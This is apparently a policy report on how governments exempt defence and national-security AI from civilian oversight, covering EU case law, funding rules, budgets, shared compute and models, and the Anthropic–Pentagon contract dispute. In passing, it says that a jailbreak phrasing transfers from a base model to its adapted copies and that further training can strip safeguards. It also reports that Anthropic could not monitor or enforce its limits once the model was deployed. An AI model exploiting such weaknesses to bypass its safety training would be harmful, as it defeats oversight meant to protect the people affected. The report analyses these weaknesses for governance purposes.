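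The Court reasoned that EU privacy law governs what telecoms firms do with their customers' data, even when a government orders it for security reasons. It does not apply when an intelligence agency intercepts communications itself, without placing a duty on a company. In that case, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights protect the people concerned. The rulings therefore matter most where the state relies on private suppliers, as most governments do for AI.

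The Court ruled out handing everyone's data to the security agencies in bulk, but it allowed a government to make companies keep everyone's records for a limited time when the country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body must be able to check whether the threat exists. The Court set similar conditions for software that scans everyone's records for signs of terrorism, and added that a person must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. These conditions come close to a rule for AI, and they require an outside reviewer, so a government's own AI board could not fill that role.

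The Court also defined national security narrowly, as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act adopt this definition and cite later judgments that applied it. In June 2021, the Court held in a case about penalty points for Latvian drivers that road safety falls outside national security. In June 2023, it held in a case against Poland that the organisation of the courts does too. These judgments would make it harder for a minister to treat a traffic system or a court's case-allocation software as a security matter.

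National courts applied the 2020 rulings differently. In April 2021 Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down the country's data retention law. In the same month France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, let the government go on requiring general retention because it found the threat serious enough, but told it to review that threat regularly. In an Irish murder case in 2022, the EU Court reaffirmed that fighting serious crime does not justify keeping everyone's data. Broad surveillance continued in France, but the rulings forced the government to give reasons that a court could examine.

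The AI Act's exemption may weaken this line of cases. The Court applied EU law to security measures because private companies carried them out, whereas Article 2(3) exempts security uses "regardless of the type of entity". A firm that runs face recognition for an intelligence agency is therefore as exempt from the Act as the agency. Verfassungsblog raises the possibility that a future ruling could bring the Act's scope back into line with the case law. The Act leaves data protection law in place, so the firm may still have to justify its use of people's faces, even though it need not document its model.

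### Exemptions outside the AI Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses a test similar to the EU's and exempts AI that serves only national defence or national security. A presidential decree specifies which systems qualify, so whoever drafts it can widen or narrow the exemption without a vote in parliament. A court can, however, refuse to apply a decree that goes further than the law allows. The planned Korean base model would serve hospitals as well as the army, so it should remain under the law, while the defence ministry's adapted version could fall outside it. The president, who issues the decree, also chairs the committee that promotes both models.

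The United States defines its exemption by type of system. The budget office's April 2025 memorandum, which requires agencies to test high-impact AI, does not cover "national security systems". A federal statute defines these as systems for intelligence work, military command, weapons and other critical military or intelligence missions. The definition excludes routine administrative software such as payroll and personnel management, so the Pentagon must apply the memorandum to a high-impact tool for hiring civilian staff. It also includes any system that the government protects at all times under its rules for classified information. A base model that the government trained on classified data and kept under those rules could therefore count as a national security system because of its secrecy, however it was used. The memorandum is weaker than a statute because the budget office can rewrite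 it without Congress.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Ukraine has signed, does not cover national defence. A state also does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention does cover ordinary police work. It has no court of its own, but people in the Council's member states, which include Britain, Serbia, Türkiye and Ukraine, can take a complaint about surveillance to the European Court of Human Rights under a separate treaty that has no general exemption for national security.

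Britain has the most developed procedure for testing a claim to an exemption. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation can set aside many data protection duties if this is necessary to safeguard national security or for defence purposes. A minister can sign a certificate that serves as conclusive proof that national security requires the exemption. Anyone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it. The data protection regulator publishes a record of certificates, leaving out details that would harm security. However, people seldom know that a certificate affects them, which weakens the right of appeal.

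The British exemption has also grown. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave police forces a general national security exemption, whereas the 2018 law had mainly allowed them to restrict particular rights. It also allows a minister to place joint work by the police and the intelligence agencies under the agencies' own data protection rules. The data protection regulator has therefore lost coverage of the kind of sharing that critics of combined roadmaps fear. But Britain keeps its civilian and defence AI strategies in separate documents, so a combined roadmap did not cause this loss.

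Türkiye's parliament had enacted no AI-specific law by April 2026, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Türkiye* says the data protection law applies to AI only when a system processes personal data. That law exempts preventive, protective and intelligence work by bodies with a legal mandate for national defence, national security, public security, public order or economic security. The exemptions for public order and economic security would cover much ordinary policing, which EU law keeps under supervision.

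Chambers reports that a government programme planned to align Turkish law with the EU's AI Act by the third quarter of 2026, and that a parliamentary commission recommended a Turkish AI law and a dedicated authority. If Türkiye copied the EU's exemption, the new law would cover police AI even where the data protection law does not. According to CMS, the government set up a Public AI Directorate within the Cybersecurity Presidency in December 2025 to coordinate AI across public institutions. The boundary of any exemption now matters more, because a body with a security mandate has a role in AI for schools, hospitals and tax offices.

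| Legal text | What it excludes | Who decides whether a system qualifies | Who can review that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The developer or user at first, then the national supervisor | National courts, with the EU Court of Justice on points of interpretation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI used only for national defence or national security | The government, by presidential decree | Courts, if a case turns on the decree |
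| US budget office memorandum | National security systems, as a federal statute defines them | The agency responsible for the system | Inspectors general and Congress; no clear route for the public |
| Council of Europe AI convention | National defence; states may also leave out activities that protect national security | Each state | No court under the convention; the European Court of Human Rights for complaints against member states |
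| UK data protection law | Many duties, where national security or defence makes this necessary | The organisation that holds the data; a minister can certify a national security claim | A tribunal, on appeal by someone directly affected; courts |
| Turkish data protection law | Preventive, protective and intelligence work for defence, security, public order or economic security | The agency that relies on the exemption | Administrative courts and the Constitutional Court |

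In every case, someone inside the government, or a company that works for it, first decides whether an exemption applies. Courts can review most of these decisions, but the exemption often removes the notice or register entry from which a claimant would have learned of the system. Britain's published certificates are useful for this reason, even with passages missing.

### Rules that nobody can count

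These exemptions also limit what researchers can learn by comparing laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Josephine Schwab and colleagues, covers the rules on general-purpose AI, a category that includes foundation models, in nineteen countries and the EU up to 30 July 2026. It includes South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Canada, but not the United States, Ukraine, Türkiye or Serbia. The researchers read each original text, and when a predefined search found no rule, they recorded its absence as a finding.

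The study left out defence and national security because its method cannot work for defence, where a rule that appears to be missing may be secret. It found exemptions comparable to the EU's across the sample, but its results cannot show whether a country with a wide exemption has strict military rules or none.

The civilian results still help to judge how much an exemption removes. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents). But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that test models have the power to act on what they find. In most of these countries, a developer whose base model serves both an army and a health service would escape few binding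 duties by claiming a defence exemption, because civilian law imposes few on the model. The exemption removes more in the EU, where the civilian duties are stronger.

The missing texts also leave Gambula's argument partly untested. Defence certification may be mandatory in practice, and in some countries it may be stricter than anything civilian law requires of a hospital's supplier. However, where the standards are unpublished, a civilian regulator who receives a former military system cannot tell which standards the system met.

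## Funding rules and budgets

Governments keep many military standards secret, but they usually publish grant rules because companies and universities need to read them before applying. These rules also determine who reviews an AI project in its first months, often years before a data protection authority or an AI regulator hears of it. The EU is the clearest example. For years it kept civilian and defence research in separate funds, each with its own ethics review, and it is now joining them.

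### The EU's two funds

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–2027, funds work ranging from cancer trials to AI. Its founding regulation required most of the programme to focus exclusively on civil applications. Researchers could still develop something an army might also want, such as a better battery, as long as their own aim was civilian. Applicants signed a declaration to that effect.

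The European Defence Fund, whose budget is roughly a tenth of Horizon Europe's, pays companies and research institutes from several countries to develop military technology together. It cannot fund weapons that international law prohibits. It also cannot fund lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control, though it can fund defences against them.

The written rules for the two ethics reviews are almost the same. Applicants assess their own project, and the European Commission screens the proposal with the help of outside experts. If the experts see serious problems, the proposal goes to a fuller assessment, and the Commission can reject it or write conditions into the grant agreement. The main difference is that the defence fund's regulation calls in particular for experts who know defence ethics.

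Both reviews have the same weakness. The Commission runs the funds and wants the projects to succeed, and it also organises the panels that could stop them. The defence fund has no independent regulator, and the civilian fund has never had one either.

### One project, two panels

Suppose a university, an ambulance service and a software company want to build a model that uses heart rate and breathing data from a wrist sensor to rank injured people by how urgently they need treatment. Ambulance crews could use it after a train crash, and army medics could use it after a missile strike.

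If the partners apply to Horizon Europe, they declare that their aim is civilian and fill in an ethics self-assessment on research volunteers, personal data and AI. They must explain how they will recruit volunteers and protect health records, and whether anyone could misuse the results. The ethics experts would probably refer a model that ranks patients for a full assessment. The assessment panel might ask how well the sensor works on dark skin, require hospital ethics committee approval before the first trial, and make the university appoint an independent adviser who reports to the Commission. These conditions become part of the contract, so the Commission can check during the project that the partners are meeting them and end the grant if they are not.

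If the partners apply to the defence fund, they also start with a self-assessment, and the university still needs the hospital committee's approval before it tests anything on volunteers. Under the Geneva Conventions, medics must treat the wounded, including enemy soldiers, in order of medical need, so the defence panel should check that the model doesn't favour one side, which the civilian panel has no reason to do. The defence panel has less reason to ask whether a tired ambulance crew would follow the model's ranking too readily when the patient is 85.

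A model reviewed by both panels would therefore get more scrutiny than a model reviewed by only one. The weak point is the handover, because neither regulation requires the second panel to read the first panel's conditions. The hospital's volunteers may also have agreed only to civilian research.

The company might also develop the model with defence money and then sell a version to ambulance services without applying to the civilian fund. No civilian ethics panel would then review the model. The AI Act would still apply to the sale, but by then the developers would have made most of their choices.

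### After the defence money runs out

Two of the defence fund's AI projects show how little outsiders can follow its work. According to Tech Policy Press, FaRADAI received €18 million to develop AI that adapts to military settings where data are scarce, and its partners include the sensor maker HENSOLDT. EU-GUARDIAN, led by the Spanish company Indra, received €13.5 million to automate the response to cyber incidents on military networks.

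Both companies also develop dual-use AI. Indra offers IndraMind for defence operations and for modernising civil infrastructure. HENSOLDT makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, though it says nobody has used the computers or the sensors for civilian purposes.

No EU institution has the authority to track a system after the defence fund stops paying for it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Tech Policy Press that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Emanuele Gambula, a lawyer who has defended military certification, said that member states' sovereignty rules out central oversight, and pointed instead to shared defence standards that national authorities can choose to adopt. Neither company has explained which internal controls keep knowledge, data and tools from passing between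 its military and civilian work. HENSOLDT referred questions about FaRADAI to the project's coordinator and the EU.

None of this shows that anything has passed from these two projects to civilian customers. Some transfers would be harmless or useful, since a tool that limits the spread of a cyber attack on an army's network could also protect a hospital's. Reuse of the method behind FaRADAI would be harder to track, because a company can reuse a way of training models without selling the original system, and no product register would record it.

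The Commission doesn't track every Horizon Europe model into use either, but Horizon Europe normally requires open access to scientific publications, so a journalist or regulator can often trace a civilian model back to its origins. A low-cost remedy for the defence fund would be a clause in each grant agreement requiring the company to tell the Commission if it sells a civilian version within, say, five years.

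### How the civil-only rule loosened

In January 2024 the European Commission opened a consultation on three options for dual-use research. The EU could keep its civilian and defence research funds separate and improve the links between them, drop the civil-only rule in parts of the next research programme, or create a new fund for dual-use work. University associations were prominent opponents of dropping the rule.

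The change came sooner than the consultation had suggested, because the Commission also reopened the current programme. In April 2025 it proposed a package of defence amendments to the EU budget. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reports that research ministers meeting that September accepted dual-use projects but wanted conditions to limit them. Parliament and the member states agreed on the package on 5 November, according to Science Business, and Parliament approved it in December by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions. The package is now in force as *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025).

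The European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025), a summary of the adopted text, describes support for dual-use work in Horizon Europe as an exception. Projects should be civilian applications with military potential and should still advance the civilian use. The exception applies mainly to the Accelerator, the European Innovation Council's scheme for start-ups. The law also changed other funds, including the one that pays for digital infrastructure such as AI "gigafactories". It allows a single project to draw on both the defence fund and another EU programme, provided they don't pay for the same costs.

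The Commission put the new rules into practice in June 2026. EUbusiness's *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that companies with dual-use AI can apply to the EIC for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million in return for shares. A separate €100 million call, also open to Ukrainian companies, funds defence technologies such as air defence and drones. No EU programme had bought shares in defence companies before.

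The summary of the December amendments lists new rules on who can apply and for what, but no change to ethics review. If ethics review is unchanged, a start-up with a dual-use model now goes through the civilian procedure, and reviewers see a military purpose that the applicant would once have had to leave out. This slightly widens what the review covers, but the benefit depends on whether people who usually review medical trials can judge a company that makes anti-drone systems.

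### The 2028–2034 proposals

The next programme would go further. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe in 2028–2034. MEPs objected to the proposal's treatment of dual-use research, among other things, at a committee hearing that October, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*. The member states agreed on most of their position in June 2026 but left the budget for later. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) describes changes that would make "dual-use by design" a principle of the whole programme and let the EIC back critical technologies with a focus on defence, up to a capped share of the innovation budget.

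The European University Association, which has more than 900 members and affiliates, argues that dual-use activities could now appear anywhere in the programme, including basic science, and that this puts the programme's civil character at risk (EUA, 2026). It would prefer clearly identified dual-use calls with strong safeguards. It opposes defence-only projects in the EIC even with the cap, but accepts that some research security measures are necessary.

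Separate calls for dual-use research, which the EUA prefers, would help oversight whether or not one supports military research. When a call is labelled dual-use, the Commission can choose suitable reviewers and an auditor can total the funding. Under dual-use by design, every panel would have to ask about military use. That might broaden reviews, since the civil-only declaration gave panels a reason not to ask, but applicants might also treat the question as a formality.

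Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its negotiating position on 10 November 2026 by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. It wants to raise the Horizon budget to €200 billion. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026), the committee also wants a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities and help draft calls for proposals. The full Parliament has not yet approved the mandate, and talks with the member states can begin only after it does so and the governments agree on funding levels.

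Defence funding is also growing in other EU programmes. The proposed European Competitiveness Fund would pool 14 existing funds. *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the committee backs a specific programme for defence research within it, which would at least make that money easier to find. In October, Parliament also approved AGILE, a €115 million programme for small defence companies. *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that AGILE will pay to adapt civilian technologies for defence.

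### What national budgets reveal

South Korea publishes little about how its AI budget divides between civilian and military uses. The 2026 budget is 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion), nearly three times the 2025 amount, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). It funds a national computing centre and the planned sovereign model, among other things. Defence and civilian services would share that model, so any split of its training cost between them would be an accounting choice.

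The price of shared hardware also doesn't show who will use it. In a separate purchase, South Korea's government spent about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 AI chips, according to the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

The defence ministry and the intelligence service lead about a tenth of the recommendations in South Korea's AI Action Plan, but this is not a good estimate of the defence share of spending, because one recommendation may cost billions of won and another may need only some officials' time. The Public Growth Fund, which is supposed to reach 150 trillion won over five years from public and private sources, is even harder to divide into civilian and defence spending. It lists both AI and defence among the industries it supports, and a loan to a company that makes military AI could count as either.

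Türkiye's action plan sets a target of spending 2% of public investment on AI. The target is easy to check if the government publishes both AI investment and total public investment, but it would not show how much of the AI money goes to defence. The percentage would also depend on whether the calculation includes the Defence Industry Support Fund, which finances many arms projects and is outside the ordinary state budget.

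Britain publishes the most detail on the military side. The UK government, in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), sets out £298 billion of defence spending over four years. Four budget lines are specifically for AI:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, a unit that rushes AI tools to the armed forces
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which supplies software to support decisions
- £80 million for AI that helps army commanders
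- £20 million for analysing underwater surveillance data

Together these come to £300 million, or about 0.1% of the total. The government acknowledges that AI spending will be "much larger than specific AI programmes" because AI is part of drones, targeting networks and fighter jets. As a result, even a government that publishes detailed defence spending can't easily state how much of it is for AI.

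Civilian and defence spending are easier to tell apart in Britain than in South Korea, because most military spending goes through the Ministry of Defence. But state investors are starting to mix the two. The National Wealth Fund, which the government set up mainly for clean energy and industry, has made its first defence investment, £25 million in the engineering company Rowden. The British Business Bank is to help invest hundreds of millions of pounds in small defence and dual-use companies. The government also scored each of its defence investment choices for economic growth, based partly on whether the research could have dual uses.

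| Budget | Public figure | Can readers separate civilian from defence AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, current programmes | Separate research and defence funds, with a €100 million defence call inside the research programme | Mostly, except for dual-use start-ups |
| South Korea, 2026 | 9.9 trillion won for AI | No |
| Türkiye, 2026–2030 | Target of 2% of public investment | No |
| United Kingdom, four years from 2026 | £298 billion for defence, with £300 million in named AI lines | Defence from civilian spending, yes; AI from other defence spending, only in part |

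These figures can't be used to rank the four, because South Korea's covers one year of AI spending, Britain's covers four years of spending on everything from submarines to soldiers' housing, and Türkiye's is a share of a total that will change every year.

Britain's parliament has a way to track spending, because the Ministry of Defence must report every year on progress and changes to the plan. The first report is due by July 2027. The government has also promised clear policy frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use, but has set no date or budget line for them.

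### Private investors

Private investment in defence and dual-use technology is also growing. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. The paper puts total private defence investment in 2025 at more than $48 billion, but it cites a market report from August 2025, so the full-year figure needs some caution. Venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU grew by about 80% in a year, from a low base, though the large later rounds that help a company expand remain rare.

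Bego describes four trends that could weaken US and Chinese dominance of the AI industry. Investment in defence and dual-use technology is booming. Commercial AI companies are becoming closer to their governments and armies, which Bego calls "patriotic tech". More governments want sovereign AI. Investors increasingly doubt that spending on the most advanced models will pay off, which could favour cheaper models that smaller countries can afford.

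The argument about small markets is the most relevant to combined roadmaps. An army can be the first large customer of a start-up that private investors consider too risky. The company grows, engineers and investors gather around it, and some of them later move to civilian products. Silicon Valley began with defence contracts, and Bego cites South Korea and Israel as more recent examples. Israel ranks seventh in one index of national AI industries but 29th by the size of its economy. Japan made dual-use work a priority for state research funding in 2026.

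The paper gives a reasonable account of how defence demand could help a small country's hospitals and schools get AI from local suppliers, but its evidence is weaker because all its examples are successes. A fair test would include countries that spent heavily on military technology and got little civilian industry from it, and would compare the results with what the same money might have done in a civilian programme. Bego describes the paper's conclusions as speculative.

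Bego's paper does not cover the ethics and governance of dual-use AI, but it warns that when a government and its AI companies depend on each other, both may feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful products. Governments may also come under pressure to cut regulation for companies they consider vital to national security. For example, a health regulator that finds a fault in a diagnostic model would then be dealing with a supplier the defence ministry cannot do without.

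### Measuring review instead of money

Budgets can show part of how much companies and laboratories depend on military funding. If a company earns 60% of its revenue from the army, or a university laboratory gets most of its grants from a defence agency, one can reasonably expect either to give military customers priority. Budgets also show what governments value, and whether funding for oversight bodies grows as fast as funding for AI.

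Spending figures can't show whether ethics reviews became laxer. An EU fund could double its share of defence projects while its ethics panels rejected more of them, or keep the share constant while the panels approved everything. South Korea's science ministry announced a record AI budget and plans to ease regulatory barriers to AI in medicine, industry and public services, but the size of the budget doesn't show which rules the ministry will relax.

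The Commission could provide better evidence by publishing, for each fund, how many proposals its ethics experts screened, how many went to a full assessment, and how many it rejected or approved with conditions. Dual-use companies entered the civilian programme only in 2026, so figures for the years before and after would allow a fair comparison. A fall in rejections might only mean that applicants had learned what panels want, but that explanation would be less likely if rejections fell among dual-use proposals and not among civilian ones.

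## Shared computers and models in contracts and company statements

Budgets rarely show how closely the civilian and military users of a shared project are connected, which depends on what they share. Two ministries that rent the same chips may never learn anything about each other, but two that train models on the same images must agree on who may see them and what the labels mean. Contracts and company statements are the best public evidence of such arrangements, although companies write their statements to win customers and governments seldom publish a whole contract.

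### Chips, models and data

A data centre with several users divides its chips among them using software called a scheduler. A hospital network submits a job, which waits in a queue and then runs on a set of chips for some hours, possibly beside an army job. If the operator keeps the jobs properly apart, neither user can read the other's data, though security researchers have occasionally found flaws that let one program recover what another left in a chip's memory. The operator knows who ran each job, when, and on how many chips. The army can affect the hospitals mainly through the site's rules, for instance by getting its jobs moved to the front of the queue.

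A shared base model is a file of numbers called weights. When the army trains a copy further on its own material, only the copy changes, so military secrets don't reach a hospital merely because it uses the same base model. They could reach the hospital if the developer used military data to train the next base model, since models can memorise parts of their training data.

Faults in the base model pass to everyone who uses a version of it. If a phrasing makes the base model ignore its safety training, it will probably work on the army's copy and the hospital's too. An army that discovers such a phrasing has a reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would help an enemy attack the army's own systems. Further training can also remove safeguards, sometimes by accident, so a safety test of the base model is weak evidence that an adapted copy is safe. The army influences civilian users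 mostly through the developer. A large defence customer can ask for a model that refuses fewer requests, and the developer may find it cheaper to change the version that everyone uses.

A shared data platform creates the closest connection, because every user can see the same records and every model trained on them learns the labellers' decisions. If soldiers labelled every adult near a trench as infantry, a railway company that trains a model on those pictures may get one that does the same.

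| Shared layer | What one user can learn about another | What one user can impose on another | What a civilian regulator should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Little, if the operator separates the jobs | Priority in the queue, security rules, a secret list of users | Hours used by each sector |
| Base model | Its likely weaknesses, since the copies share them | Changes to the next version, through the developer | Tests of each adapted copy, and notice of faults |
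| Data platform | Whatever the shared records contain | Labels and conditions of access | Where the data came from, and who has used it |

### South Korea's general-purpose models in the army

South Korea's science ministry runs a competition to build a sovereign AI model for general use. In May 2026 SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, agreed with the defence ministry to adapt its entry, A.X K1, for military use. By August the company had supplied the model in three quantised versions and planned to supply its successor, A.X K2, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"*. Quantising stores a model's weights with less precision so that it runs on fewer or cheaper chips. This usually changes the answers only slightly, but a safety test of the full model does not strictly cover the quantised versions.

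The terms of the agreement do not appear to be public. Kim Tae-yoon, who leads SK Telecom's model development, said that customers in defence, government and manufacturing run the model in a closed environment on their own premises and that no confidential data leaves it. This protects the army's secrets, but it also means that SK Telecom probably cannot see how soldiers use the model or where it fails. Kim did not mention three terms that would matter more to a civilian regulator: who tests the adapted copies, whether the army must report faults in the base model, and whether SK Telecom may use what it learns from the army in its civilian products.

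Civilian safety duties probably do not apply when the army uses the model, because of the AI Basic Act's defence exemption. Few duties may apply even to the base model, A.X K1, because the Act's safety rules for the most powerful models start at a high threshold of training computation, which it may not reach.

The main outside check on the base model is the competition. In the second round, SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points, ahead of the start-up Upstage (69.9) and LG AI Research (69.0), according to *'독파모 평가 1위' 이어 '모두의 AI'까지…SKT, 정부 AI 사업서 '존재감'* (안, 2026). SK Telecom also scored highest on a state benchmark that covers Korean and reliability. These scores compare developers, and a model can win without being safe enough for a particular hospital or army unit.

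The same article describes a large civilian use of A.X K2. SK Telecom's consortium is one of three that the science ministry chose in August to run "AI for Everyone", a public service open to all South Koreans. The company planned a trial version for October and a full launch by the end of the year. Its assistant would answer questions and make phone calls and bookings for users, who could reach it by app, phone or text message. SK Telecom therefore expects to supply related models to both soldiers and the whole population. There is no sign that the defence ministry has asked for changes to the public version, but such a request might not become public.

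Outsiders can at least examine the common starting point, A.X K2. SK Telecom put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to Telecompaper's *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use*.

SK Telecom's separate bid to build a cybersecurity model includes testing by outside universities, which its account of the defence work does not mention. *SKT·업스테이지, '사이버 보안 특화 AI' 개발 맞손…보안 9개사 참여* (서, 2026) reports that SK Telecom and Upstage would build the model with nine security companies. Korea University and Soongsil University would test its performance and safety separately from the developers. The defence ministry could ask for the same arrangement if the university testers had security clearances.

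Two companies that the science ministry had dropped from its competition in January 2026 also turned to defence. Naver Cloud, part of the group that runs South Korea's main search engine, set up its first team solely for military work in June, according to *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026). It wants to combine its HyperCLOVA X model with its own cloud and data centres. It also wants to link the army's central computers to smaller ones on ships, at frontline bases and in mobile command posts. Its engineers would work alongside military units, much as those of the American company Palantir do. NC AI and the vehicle maker Hyundai Rotem won a contract from the state's Agency for Defense Development. NC AI will build a "world model", which predicts how physical surroundings change, to train groups of military robots in simulation.

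The science ministry can no longer use the state competition to put pressure on Naver and NC AI. It can still tell SK Telecom to fix a fault before the next round of evaluation. To make the same demand of Naver, it would have to rely on the AI Basic Act, which does not cover purely military products.

### Who gets time on public computers

South Korea's government has given up some control over its planned national computing centre. No company bid when the state insisted on a 51% stake, so it cut the public share to under 30%, and a group led by Samsung SDS, an IT company, took on the project. A mostly private operator may treat its customer list as a trade secret even when there is no military reason for secrecy. The government itself chooses who uses the chips it buys, through calls for applications from companies and universities. The defence ministry is planning a separate data centre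 for military and civilian users.

Companies in Ukraine's Defence AI Factory, a support programme for military developers, need somewhere to train their models, and the country's separate AI Factory is the obvious place. It will be small. Ukraine plans to have 50 petaflops in 2030, equivalent to between 50 and 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips depending on the precision of the calculations, while South Korea bought 13,000 chips in one purchase. With so little capacity, the order in which users get access matters more than the list of permitted users. One military training run could delay work for schools and hospitals by weeks. Ukraine's future digital regulator will also need chips to test models, and may have to request them from the ministry whose projects it is checking.

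Türkiye's state research council, TÜBİTAK, gives academics time on a national computing service called TRUBA. TÜBİTAK also has an institute that develops missiles and guided bombs. TÜBİTAK does not appear to publish TRUBA usage totals for each institute, which would show whether this one uses the service. Under the 2026 action plan, the president's AI board decides on resources, which presumably include computing.

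The EU has the best reporting practices to build on. EuroHPC, its supercomputing body, awards computing time through open calls and lists the winning projects publicly. The planned AI gigafactories will be harder to monitor because private consortia will build them and sell much of the capacity, and the EU has loosened its funding rules to allow dual-use work.

| Scheme | Who may use it | Who allocates time | Public record of defence use |
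|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's national computing centre | Companies, universities and public bodies | The mostly private operator, within government policy | None yet; the centre is not open |
| Ukraine's AI Factory | Defence, education and the public sector | Probably the digital ministry and its enterprise Diia | None yet; due by December 2028 |
| Türkiye's TRUBA | Mainly researchers | TÜBİTAK | Apparently no separate total |
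| EU gigafactories | Companies, researchers and public bodies | Private operators, and the EU for the time it buys | None yet; EuroHPC lists winning projects on its current machines |

All four could publish annual totals of the hours used by defence, internal security and civilian projects. An enemy would learn very little from these totals, but members of parliament could see whether the army was crowding out the health service.

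### Ukrainian battlefield data in British companies

Zelenskyy and Burnham signed a data agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, making Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, Ukraine's platform for training military models. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that British companies and researchers may use the platform to train and test their systems. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine opened it a month later to British companies that develop AI for drones.

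The platform receives images of tanks, artillery, aircraft and infantry from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. Ukraine's defence ministry says systems trained on these images analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. These figures measure military usefulness, but a civilian buyer would also need to know how often the systems mistake civilians for soldiers.

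The UK's partnership with Ukraine will start with defence and national security, but the British government also sees potential in everything from air traffic control to train systems (Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, 2026). Three British companies, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are running pilot projects. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into a giant sensor that uses AI to detect nearby activity, and the government says it draws on Ukrainian data. It will first protect a defence site from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". The government suggests airports, prisons, railways and energy plants as later sites.

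Using the sensor against protesters already takes the project beyond the battlefield. Protest outside a military base is usually lawful in Britain, and a system that warns guards of people approaching does not by itself distinguish a demonstrator from a spy. The defence ministry can set its own rules for the base. If a railway company installs the same system, the data protection regulator could demand an impact assessment, but only if the system handles information about identifiable people. A cable that registers footsteps may not, so data protection law might not apply unless the company added cameras or phone data. Britain has no general AI law that would apply instead.

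The public description of the agreement leaves out the terms that would help a regulator most: who owns a model that a British company trains on the platform, whether the company may sell it for civilian use, and whether Ukraine must be told. Britain's science department issued the announcement jointly with the defence ministry and the prime minister's office. Since the science department also sponsors the data protection regulator, it would be well placed to ask for such terms before the first civilian sale.

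### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented contract dispute over military AI began with a model that the American government shared widely. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, since 2024. In 2025 they began to use Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and Anthropic agreed to supply it to all three branches of government. The account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

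Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A safeguard in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

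In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use a Cold War law to compel it to supply the model without restrictions.

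Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk in early March.

Under Secretary Emil Michael made the government's case in a four-page memorandum about control in wartime. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable or alter its model during operations, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations, and later explained that company leaders had said in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to a prohibition. A commander would reasonably dislike having to make that call, but the rest of the argument fared badly in court because the government conceded that Anthropic's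 technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. Michael also emailed Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

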